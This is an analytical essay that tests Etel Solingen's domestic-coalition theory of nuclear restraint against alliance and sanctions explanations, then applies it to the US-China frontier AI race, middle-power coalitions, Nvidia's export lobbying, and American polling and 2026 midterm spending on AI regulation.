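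Lanoszka notes that Taiwan and South Korea both relapsed after the United States had punished them, and that South Korean violations of inspection rules continued into the early 1980s. In 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same kind of nuclear protection as Japan. South Korea already had it, along with American nuclear weapons on its soil. The relapses are a problem for both explanations, because interest in nuclear weapons survived both American pressure and a government that depended on exports.

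### Egypt and Libya changed course

Following one country over time can be a better test than comparing countries, because its location and enemies stay much the same. Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser relied on state industry and Arab nationalism, as Solingen's inward-looking leaders do. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) dates Egypt's pursuit of nuclear weapons from 1965 to 1974. Anwar Sadat succeeded Nasser in 1970, but the programme ended only in 1974, the year he began opening the economy to foreign investors.

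Superpower protection cannot explain Egypt's nuclear restraint, because no superpower had promised to defend it. A chain reaction of proliferation would have led Egypt to match Israel. But Sadat was also moving from the Soviet camp to the American one after the 1973 war, and he wanted Washington's help in recovering territory from Israel. Solingen can treat this shift as part of the same economic strategy, while her critics can attribute it to American influence. The dates are also open to dispute, because another widely used dataset does not count Egypt as having pursued nuclear weapons.

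Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya throughout its pursuit of nuclear weapons, from 1970 until December 2003, when he agreed to give up the programme. He wanted an end to sanctions that kept foreign money and technology out of Libya's oil industry, which fits Solingen's account. But American and British forces had invaded Iraq nine months earlier, citing its supposed weapons of mass destruction, so he may have feared that Libya would be next. Both motives favoured giving up the programme, and the timing of his decision doesn't show how much each one mattered.

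Rebels killed Gaddafi in 2011. The Wilson Center observed that two dictators who had ended their nuclear programmes had lost their regimes and their lives within a decade. Other dictators may conclude that giving up a programme would endanger them personally, even if it brought in foreign investment. A leader's wish to survive politically would then be a reason to keep the programme.

### Japan had several reasons to hold back

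Japan had an American security guarantee, a public that hated nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, institutional limits on its armed forces, and a ruling party committed to growth through exports. Solingen concludes that these together made its nuclear restraint almost inevitable. No single factor explains it, although she thinks the party's economic strategy linked the other three.

She offers some evidence against giving the alliance too much weight. Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its trust in American protection was at its lowest. President Nixon and other officials had hinted that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb. If outside pressure had been the main restraint, Japan should have wavered then. Lanoszka is less reassured, because Japan kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, either of which can supply material for weapons, and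 because the Ford administration did not press Japan as hard as it could have for clear commitments.

### The threat to abandon West Germany

West Germany wanted its own bomb even though it had perhaps the strongest protection the United States has ever given an ally: a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons to which West German soldiers had physical access. Drawing on West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969, Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that protection alone may not stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the protector may also need to threaten to withdraw it.

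As Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50*, an ally in a dangerous region can never be certain its protector will stay, so it wants nuclear weapons as insurance. Twelve of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued them during the Cold War. To dissuade such an ally, the protector must threaten to abandon it if it goes ahead and promise to stay if it stops. The threat works if the ally cannot defend itself alone. West Germany could not, and Gerzhoy finds that American threats and promises together made its leaders back away from nuclear weapons.

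The promises mattered as much as the threats. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a nuclear force under joint NATO control, Bonn began to consider its own nuclear options again. Miller asks how much reassurance would have been enough, and why Bonn began pursuing a nuclear option if it could foresee the American response. He suggests that the United States gained a credible reputation for enforcing nuclear restraint only in the 1970s.

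West Germany is a serious problem for Solingen's argument because its government depended on exporters as much as almost any in the world, yet it wanted nuclear weapons. In a reply to earlier critics who stressed alliances, Solingen argues that leaders always weigh foreign threats and promises through domestic politics, and that domestic coalitions therefore determine which governments give in. That could explain why West Germany backed down, but not why it wanted the weapons in the first place.

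Timing may be the missing explanation. Miller argues that foreign penalties gave exporters a stake in nuclear policy only from the 1970s, after West Germany had backed down. If this is right, open economies favour restraint only where building the bomb puts their trade at risk.

Lanoszka doubts that threatening to abandon an ally works well to keep it from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally often wants them because it fears abandonment, so the threat can make it want them more. He thinks a protector's economic and technological power works better. This is close to Solingen's view, because such pressure hurts most where the government relies on the support of people who trade.

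### What the statistical studies found

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a dataset covering many countries and estimated how a country's characteristics changed its chance of exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons, which they treated as separate stages. Nuclear weapons programmes were more common in countries that faced a threatening environment, lacked a great power's protection, were more economically developed or were weakly integrated into the world economy. The finding on economic integration supports Solingen, while the findings on threats and protection support her rivals.

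Way and Weeks later tested a different domestic explanation, that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, using data from 1946 to 2009. These dictators personally control the army, the ruling party and senior appointments. For the years up to 1999, the study identified them with eight questions, such as whether people could reach high office only through the leader's favour. Personalist rulers were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of the years they governed, compared with 2.1 per cent for all other governments. Using a second set of programme dates, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent.

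A dictator of this kind fears a coup and so avoids building a capable army. A nuclear programme offers protection against foreign enemies and relies on scientists, who are less likely than generals to seize power. Nobody at home can easily stop the spending, and foreign condemnation may even help the dictator pose as the nation's defender.

After allowing for differences in wealth, military resources and the number of neighbouring countries, Way and Weeks found that personalist rulers had about five times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons, or six with the alternative dates. Some of that gap could arise because badly run programmes drag on for decades, so they also looked only at who started a programme. In one version of that test, a personalist ruler was about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. But there were only 17 starts worldwide by one count and 15 by the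 other, and the result was less certain.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that this form of outside pressure has mainly deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions have looked useless since the late 1970s because they have not halted programmes already under way. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb and 15 of them depend on American trade. A credible threat of sanctions stops those 15, while the other five go ahead despite being sanctioned. The record would show five failures and no successes, although the threat prevented three-quarters of the programmes. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses the same reasoning to explain why recent nuclear aspirants have all been outside the American sphere of influence.

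Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, used data from 1945 to 2012 to study programmes that governments gave up, and found that lasting cooperative commitments were the most effective way to encourage a reversal, while coercion often made matters worse. This need not contradict Miller, since a threat that deters a hesitant government may make one that has already started a programme more determined to continue.

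In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important, using several methods. One method re-estimates each variable's effect alongside many different combinations of the others. Another fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest. Most of the variables did not strongly explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and even fewer improved predictions. This weakens claims about the effects of both trade and threats, but a weak correlation does not prove that a cause has no effect.

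### Why the evidence leaves room for both sides

Fewer than 20 nuclear programme starts are too few to test 31 explanations. Counting each country once per year makes the dataset much larger, but 30 years of Libyan nuclear work under Gaddafi were not 30 independent decisions. Researchers still disagree even about the effect of the NPT. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

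The causes may also have changed over time. *Research*, Kaplow's online summary of several projects, describes fitting statistical models to one period and testing them on others. The tests showed that the forces behind proliferation had shifted, so a pattern from the 1950s may be a poor guide to the 1990s.

In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) also object that statistical studies such as Bell's measure trade as a share of the economy, which does not show who holds power. Park, for example, adopted his export strategy in 1964, when South Korea still traded very little. None of Bell's 31 variables measures the political strength of coalitions that want an open economy.

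The objection is fair, but testing her theory requires classifying coalitions independently of their nuclear record, which is harder without trade figures. For example, if Gaddafi counts as an internationalizing leader in 2003 partly because he gave up the nuclear programme, using that label to explain his decision is circular. One remedy would be to have people who do not know a country's nuclear history classify its governments.

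Many of the proposed causes also occur together. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were exporting economies under American protection, so their restraint fits both explanations. North Korea, Iraq and Libya had personalist rulers, closed economies and hostile relations with Washington. The most useful cases are those in which the causes did not occur together. Egypt gave up its programme without a superpower's guarantee, and Pakistan kept its programme despite American commitments, so protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. West Germany shows that an export economy was not sufficient either.

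### Does restraint at home need a penalty from abroad?

The best explanation of the cases is that foreign penalties and domestic coalitions worked together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sanctions over a nuclear programme would cost a country's exporters and banks 10, and that its leader would gain 4 from having the bomb. A leader who depends heavily on those groups might count 80 per cent of their loss, or 8, which is more than the gain, and would hold back. A leader who relies on the army and state firms might count only 10 per cent, or 1, and would build. If the penalty fell to 4, the first leader would count a loss of only 3.2 and would build too. This example shows why the same threat can work on Taiwan and fail on North Korea, and why a coalition of exporters may not be enough once the threat weakens.

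Solingen's other mechanism, the reformers' wish to cut the state sector, could work without a foreign penalty, and there is some evidence for it in Argentina. In East Asia, however, her explanation depends on access to foreign markets, capital and technology, which outsiders could take away.

Anderson and colleagues argue that the United States is losing its ability to impose such penalties. On one index of the resources needed for conventional war, its share of world power fell from more than 20 per cent in the 1960s, when it was pressing West Germany, to 13 per cent in 2016, while China's rose from 11 per cent in 1989 to 23 per cent in 2016. A country under American sanctions can now find other customers. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022 than in 2017, when those sales were not under American sanctions. The United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built nuclear reactors begun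 after 2000, while China and Russia supplied 19. When the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium.

American promises have become less reliable too. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after a change of president. In a later survey, 72 per cent of Iranians agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile. Politicians who want to trade restraint for access to world markets have a weaker case at home if the next American president may take that access away.

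Washington still appears willing to act despite its declining leverage. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two countries have since fought a war. Anderson and colleagues also expect the United States to keep its control over financial networks longer than its other advantages. But bombing an adversary is little evidence that Washington would cut off trade with an ally, and most of the governments that gave in to American pressure were allies of the United States or depended on it.

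Those allies now have more reason to doubt American protection. In April 2023, Washington promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, and in return Seoul repeated its existing promise not to build nuclear weapons. Germans are again debating nuclear protection too. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, reports that the vice-chancellor, Lars Klingbeil, is open to talks about French nuclear protection, while some members of the nationalist Alternative for Germany want German nuclear weapons. Solingen's theory would predict the nationalists' demand, but members of the governing parties are also looking for a substitute for American protection, as Gerzhoy and Lanoszka would predict.

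## Does the nuclear account cover the states that lead in AI?

In 1994 Solingen limited her theory to fence-sitters and accepted that military rivalry explains, almost by itself, why the first five nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, built their weapons. She also thinks that giving up existing weapons hurts a leader more at home than ending an unfinished programme. Both disappoint scientists and contractors, but scrapping an arsenal also takes away something that generals and voters have come to rely on.

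The United States and China resemble the first nuclear powers on both counts. Each sees the other as its main rival, and each already has companies selling advanced models. According to *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the two countries host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 of the 86 cutting-edge models of 2024.

However, Solingen left out the great powers because of when they made their choice, not because of their size. They began building nuclear weapons before the world economy was highly integrated and before there was a treaty against the weapons. American and Chinese leaders face very different conditions as they make their choices about AI. Solingen (2020), in *(Re)Evaluating the Politics of Global Supply Chains*, points out that the Cold War superpowers had no mutually beneficial trade to lose, whereas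 more than half of China's exports include parts or materials from other countries. Both governments therefore have supporters who would suffer from a break between the two economies. But no stronger power can penalise either government for building frontier AI, and no treaty prohibits it.

### Predictions for the leaders and for second-tier states

Applied strictly, the theory predicts nothing about the United States or China, so it does not challenge the realist expectation that both will race whoever governs them. The theory can be applied more loosely, because American and Chinese leaders also need supporters to stay in power. A government that depends on trade should then be more willing to accept restraint than a nationalist one. It should also find it easier to slow the next generation of models than to withdraw models people already use.

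Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf monarchies are more like fence-sitters. They have money, talent or industry they could put into frontier AI, but none has committed to matching the leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count of notable models released in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Solingen's theory would predict that governments relying on exports and foreign technology will stay out of the race if joining it would endanger their access to chips, models and markets. It would also predict that nationalist governments will be more willing to accept that risk and build their own systems.

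Japan's Noetra project is a poor test of Solingen's theory, even though it involves the sort of banks and exporters that Solingen would expect to oppose a nuclear programme. The project is developing Japanese models for robots and factories. It has drawn investment from 44 companies and organisations, including the bank MUFG, and Sony and Honda are taking part in the research. But it does not aim at the most capable general-purpose models, and nobody has threatened Japan over it. Japan plans to run it on about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Under Solingen's theory, exporters have little reason to object when there is no foreign penalty.

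### Why exporters may favour racing

When the United States threatened a major break in economic relations with South Korea over its nuclear programme, the South Korean economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year on average. Building a bomb would have put at risk the American and Japanese loans, investors and markets that the country's exporters depended on, and the foreign-built reactors that its industry was counting on for electricity.

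Unlike a nuclear programme, leading in AI attracts customers and capital. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in American AI approached 286 billion dollars in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. A government that slowed its AI companies would put some of this money at risk. The exporters and investors who would press a government to give up a nuclear programme may therefore press it to race in AI.

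In the earlier sanctions example, a leader gained 4 from the bomb, while exporters and banks lost 10. The leader counted 80 per cent of that loss if exporters and banks were the main supporters, but only 10 per cent if the army and state firms were. Now suppose the programme is frontier AI, and exporters and banks earn 10 from it instead of losing 10.

| Leader's main supporters | Programme costs exporters and banks 10 | Programme earns them 10 |
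|---|---|---|
| Exporters and banks | 4 − 8 = −4, so holds back | 4 + 8 = 12, so races |
| Army and state firms | 4 − 1 = 3, so builds | 4 + 1 = 5, so races |

The leader who was willing to give up the bomb is now the more eager of the two to race. A foreign penalty could still change this leader's mind, but it would have to exceed 15, enough to wipe out the exporters' gain of 10 and cost them more than another 5, since 80 per cent of 5 is 4. For the leader who relies on the army and state firms, the penalty would have to exceed 50.

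Many exporters do not sell AI. Solingen noted in 2020 that American farmers and manufacturers had lost business when China retaliated against American tariffs. These exporters have reason to want calmer relations with China, but a government can calm trade relations without slowing AI.

Solingen's purely domestic mechanism also fits AI poorly. Market reformers in Argentina and Brazil wanted to cut nuclear programmes because they were a costly part of the state. Frontier AI in the United States belongs mainly to private companies, so a politician who wants a smaller state has no comparable programme to close and may want to cut safety rules instead. The mechanism might work better where taxpayers fund the computing. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money. A finance minister looking for savings could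 oppose such a scheme without any view on AI safety.

### What chip makers want

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, is the clearest case of an exporter that benefits from the race, and it has lobbied hard to keep selling abroad. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and that it went from four lobbyists to 34. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that Nvidia supported export controls but needed to "compete around the world". He also argued that China would not accept deliberately weakened chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

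Nvidia was then fighting the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have required chip makers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The White House sided with Nvidia, and Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill. Weeks later, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

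Microsoft and Amazon, which also have worldwide interests, took the opposite side. They supported the bill because it would have protected their own supply of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Business Standard's *White House urges Congress to block bill curbing Nvidia's China chip sales* (2025) adds that the bill would have made it easier to send chips to American-owned data centres in places like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An observer could not have predicted which side a company would take from its dependence on world markets. The companies disagreed over who should get the chips, and neither side was asking for less AI.

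Chip makers do lose money from the rivalry between the two governments. Nvidia earned 2.4 billion dollars from selling less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Both companies could lose sales under three bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the new defence bill. One, the Match Act, would force American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

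These companies therefore have a reason to want less hostility between Washington and Beijing, but also more AI development, since every new data centre needs chips. An exporter threatened with sanctions over its country's nuclear programme could protect its sales by persuading the government to give up the programme, whereas if Nvidia persuaded Washington to slow AI, its best customers would buy fewer chips.

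Nvidia's main argument for open exports, which resembles one of Solingen's, is that shutting the company out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market. Nvidia and its American rival AMD have also warned that overly broad limits could make China develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but Solingen also called the American trade and technology war a gift to the inward-looking camp in China. More open sales might weaken that camp and make the rivalry less hostile, but they would also give Chinese developers more computing power, which could speed up the race.

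### The inward turn in Washington and Beijing

Solingen thinks the United States and China have both moved away from the open economic strategies she associates with restraint. In a 2017 article for East Asia Forum, she described the voters who elected Donald Trump as "inward-looking constituencies" wary of globalisation. By 2020 she was blaming growing conflict in East Asia on "inward-oriented hyper-nationalist models" in both countries, under Trump and Xi Jinping.

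Solingen (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Global Supply Chains*, describes how Chinese and American policies encouraged each other. From about 2013 China gave less priority to maximising growth, and in 2015 it launched a plan for self-reliance in several industries. Trump responded with tariffs in 2018, partly because of Chinese subsidies and forced technology transfers, and China pushed harder for self-reliance. After the Biden administration proposed making American supply chains more resilient, China set high local-content requirements for government purchases of 315 kinds of goods. Solingen had found the same pattern among nuclear rivals, where nationalists on one side of a border helped nationalists on the other.

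If Solingen is right about this turn, her theory predicts less cooperation on AI, more suspicion of inspectors and more support for national programmes, at least until more outward-looking coalitions return to power. She suggests in *The Visible Hand* that the contest between the two strategies inside the United States and China may decide the future of global supply chains. By the same reasoning, a change of government could make an AI agreement easier even if the balance of power stayed the same.

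The Trump administration does not fit the label neatly. It imposed tariffs that most American companies opposed, but it also lifted limits on chip exports to many countries in May 2025 and sided with Nvidia over sales to China. Its policy of taking a share of the revenue from those sales combines openness to trade with state control, much as Solingen's hybrid governments do. China is even harder to classify. Solingen admits that outsiders cannot easily judge the strength of the two camps under Xi.

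China and the United States can still hurt each other's economies. In an interview with Kuo (2025), in *Economic Statecraft and Supply Chains in the Asia-Pacific*, Solingen described an agreement the two governments reached in London in June 2025. At least for a time, China eased its controls on critical minerals, and the United States eased its controls on advanced chips and the software and machines for making them. This shows that American and Chinese leaders respond to economic pressure. But each used the pressure to get supplies it wanted, including technology for AI, and neither asked the other to slow its AI development.

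A return to open-market politics in both capitals would thus solve only part of the problem. Inspectors might gain access more easily, and leaders might have less use for a foreign enemy. But companies would still earn more by leading, and a government that depended on their success would still have reason to help them race. Solingen's theory is therefore more useful for predicting how hostile the AI race will be than how fast it will go.

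### Could second-tier states create the missing penalty?

Second-tier states cannot order American or Chinese companies to slow down, but they can decide whether to buy from them. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that such states use their buying power together. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), the two want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union to open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety standards. Companies would have to test their models before release and accept independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

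Brookings offers some support for the idea. Large American technology companies have previously changed their behaviour to keep access to the European market. Public authorities in the European Union also buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, services and works a year. Exclusion from these markets could hurt a company that needs foreign revenue to pay for its data centres.

Testing before release would do little to slow the race, however, because companies could still use their unreleased models internally. To penalise racing itself, the coalition would have to make access depend on how a company trains its models and uses them before release. For instance, it could admit only companies that observe a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed. Companies would resist that much more than an audit of a finished product, and outsiders would need access to their data centres to check that they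 were complying.

The coalition would also have to hold together. Suppose a company gains 10 by ignoring the rules, and each of five equal markets is worth 3 to it. If all five shut it out, it loses 15 and has reason to comply. If two let it in, it loses only 9 and is better off ignoring the rules. Every government would be tempted to let the company in, because its own businesses want the best models.

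Some states could also threaten to withhold supplies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of ASML's machines, which any country needs to make the most advanced chips. Limiting chips would affect training as well as sales, so it comes closer to a penalty for racing. But Liu also notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Such a threat may work only until the target finds another source. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a weapon, because Europe, Japan and South Korea need American processors, models and cloud services just as much.

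The United States could retaliate against a coalition by attaching conditions to chip sales, imposing trade measures on semiconductors or using its military alliances to discourage members. It has also begun to organise its own group. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In the draft, the department warns that countries cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The department may not send the letter, but the draft shows how the United States might use access to technology to reward loyalty rather than restraint.

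Under the nuclear arrangement, the superpowers could punish weaker states. Hatz describes an argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the weapons from spreading. A coalition of second-tier states would instead have to impose costs on the strongest countries in AI without their consent. One adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 doubted that this was possible yet. The adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development (reported in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*), and concluded that Canada should build a coalition first.

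It is also unclear whether second-tier governments want restraint. That same month, an American export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI proves decisive and the United States remains unreliable, a country that wants independence will have to build its own frontier system, whatever the cost. He doubts this outcome is inevitable but thinks the evidence increasingly points to it. West Germany had a similar reason for wanting nuclear weapons when it doubted American protection.

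Most proposals for coalitions reflect this worry about dependence. ECFR wants a club whose members would share the cost of developing frontier AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help bring middle powers together. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan could threaten to switch to freely downloadable models or European chip designs if the United States restricted access. Brookings aims more modestly to keep some choice of suppliers, and proposes that governments promise to buy from one another's companies. These plans might make their members harder to bully, but they would add developers and customers to the race. A government that had spent billions on a national AI champion would also have a new domestic reason to oppose limits on it.

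A coalition might have more influence if people inside the leading countries wanted the same rules. One policy advocate told the Ottawa meeting that people working on frontier models at several American companies were very concerned about the pace and wanted second-tier states to act. Putnam's study of the Bonn summit found that foreign demands can help a domestic group that already wants a policy but cannot win alone. For example, a market rule that required embedded evaluators would give worried employees a commercial argument to take to their managers. It would also give members of Congress who favour evaluators evidence that American companies could operate with them.

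## Do American politicians gain or lose by restraining AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters gave Democrats control of Congress after many of them campaigned against the technology industry. This does not prove that a politician gains votes by slowing frontier AI, because voters had plenty of other reasons to reject Republicans, and many people who dislike AI are thinking of their jobs or a data centre near their home.

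### What voters want

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent called it too fast and 8 per cent too slow. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was too fast. The question did not cover what people would give up for a slower pace.

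Other pollsters did mention a downside to restraint. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks of AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026 found less agreement. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. People who voted Republican for president in 2024 favoured a pause by only 44 to 40 per cent, compared with 58 to 28 per cent among those who voted Democratic. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) adds that 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

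The two polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the gap between them does not measure how much support a slowdown loses when voters think of China. To measure that, a pollster would have to mention China to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers.

Many voters want both slower AI development and an American lead. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and the preferred course was to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician can satisfy both wishes only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to give some up. Republican voters would be harder to win over to an international agreement. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and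 49 per cent preferred it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred independent action.

Competition with China still ranks low among the public's priorities. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Labow reports that 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 per cent trusted Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more.

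### What the November elections rewarded

Voters' anger about AI was clearest in the fight over data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new one in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting construction, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

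Republicans who switched late to restraining AI gained little from it. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called this a pause in name only and promised a real moratorium.

The elections are weaker evidence about frontier AI. When survey researchers writing for Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 adults in August why they opposed data centres, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility prices. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A company could satisfy many of these people by building somewhere else, or by paying for its own power and water. But if enough large states refuse construction, companies will have less computing power for training,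 whatever the voters' reasons.

It is also hard to say how many seats the issue moved. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25, and the link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have opposed data centres because they had already turned against President Trump, who championed them. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) notes that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. CBS News' wider analysis of the exit polls (2026) attributes the Democratic victory largely to the economy and Trump.

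### What the campaign money bought

Two groups financed by the technology industry fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 had won and two were in races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates had won.

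Those win rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points out that both groups also stayed out of most general elections.

The clearest example is the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI law would make them targets, even if their supporters outspent their opponents.

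However, the victory cost Leading the Future further donations. OpenAI's staff protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

The industry's spending did not always win politicians over. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks legislators now fear voters on AI much more than they fear the industry's spending. But the industry needs fewer allies than its opponents do, because it only has to stop a bill at one stage, while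 the bill's supporters must get it through every stage.

Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states around the time of the midterms. According to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, 88 per cent wanted the party's 2028 presidential nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 83 per cent wanted the nominee to refuse AI companies' money. A group that favours regulation presented the results, which is a reason for some caution. If the figures are right, Anthropic's support could embarrass the Democratic candidates who agree with it.

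### How companies used the race with China

Technology companies were using China to argue against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument from then to January 2025, when Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war". Scale AI and Palantir, another defence contractor, also cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. In Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", according to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America.

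Transformer is not a neutral observer of this debate, because its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risk. And an argument can be true even if a company profits from it. But the history shows that the argument is flexible, since the Biden administration used it to justify restricting chip exports and the Trump administration used it to justify removing domestic rules.

The goal of beating China also crosses party lines. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China" and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Sixteen months later, Altman endorsed a slowdown. Politicians who had relied on the industry's warnings about China then had to explain why they disagreed with the people who had issued them.

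### Can the supporters of limits stay together?

The groups that want limits on AI have so far cooperated best when they had something to block. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among those who objected to that provision, while two software and technology trade associations supported the draft. Conservatives also dislike overriding the states. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) surveyed voters three times in 2025 and found overwhelming opposition in both parties.

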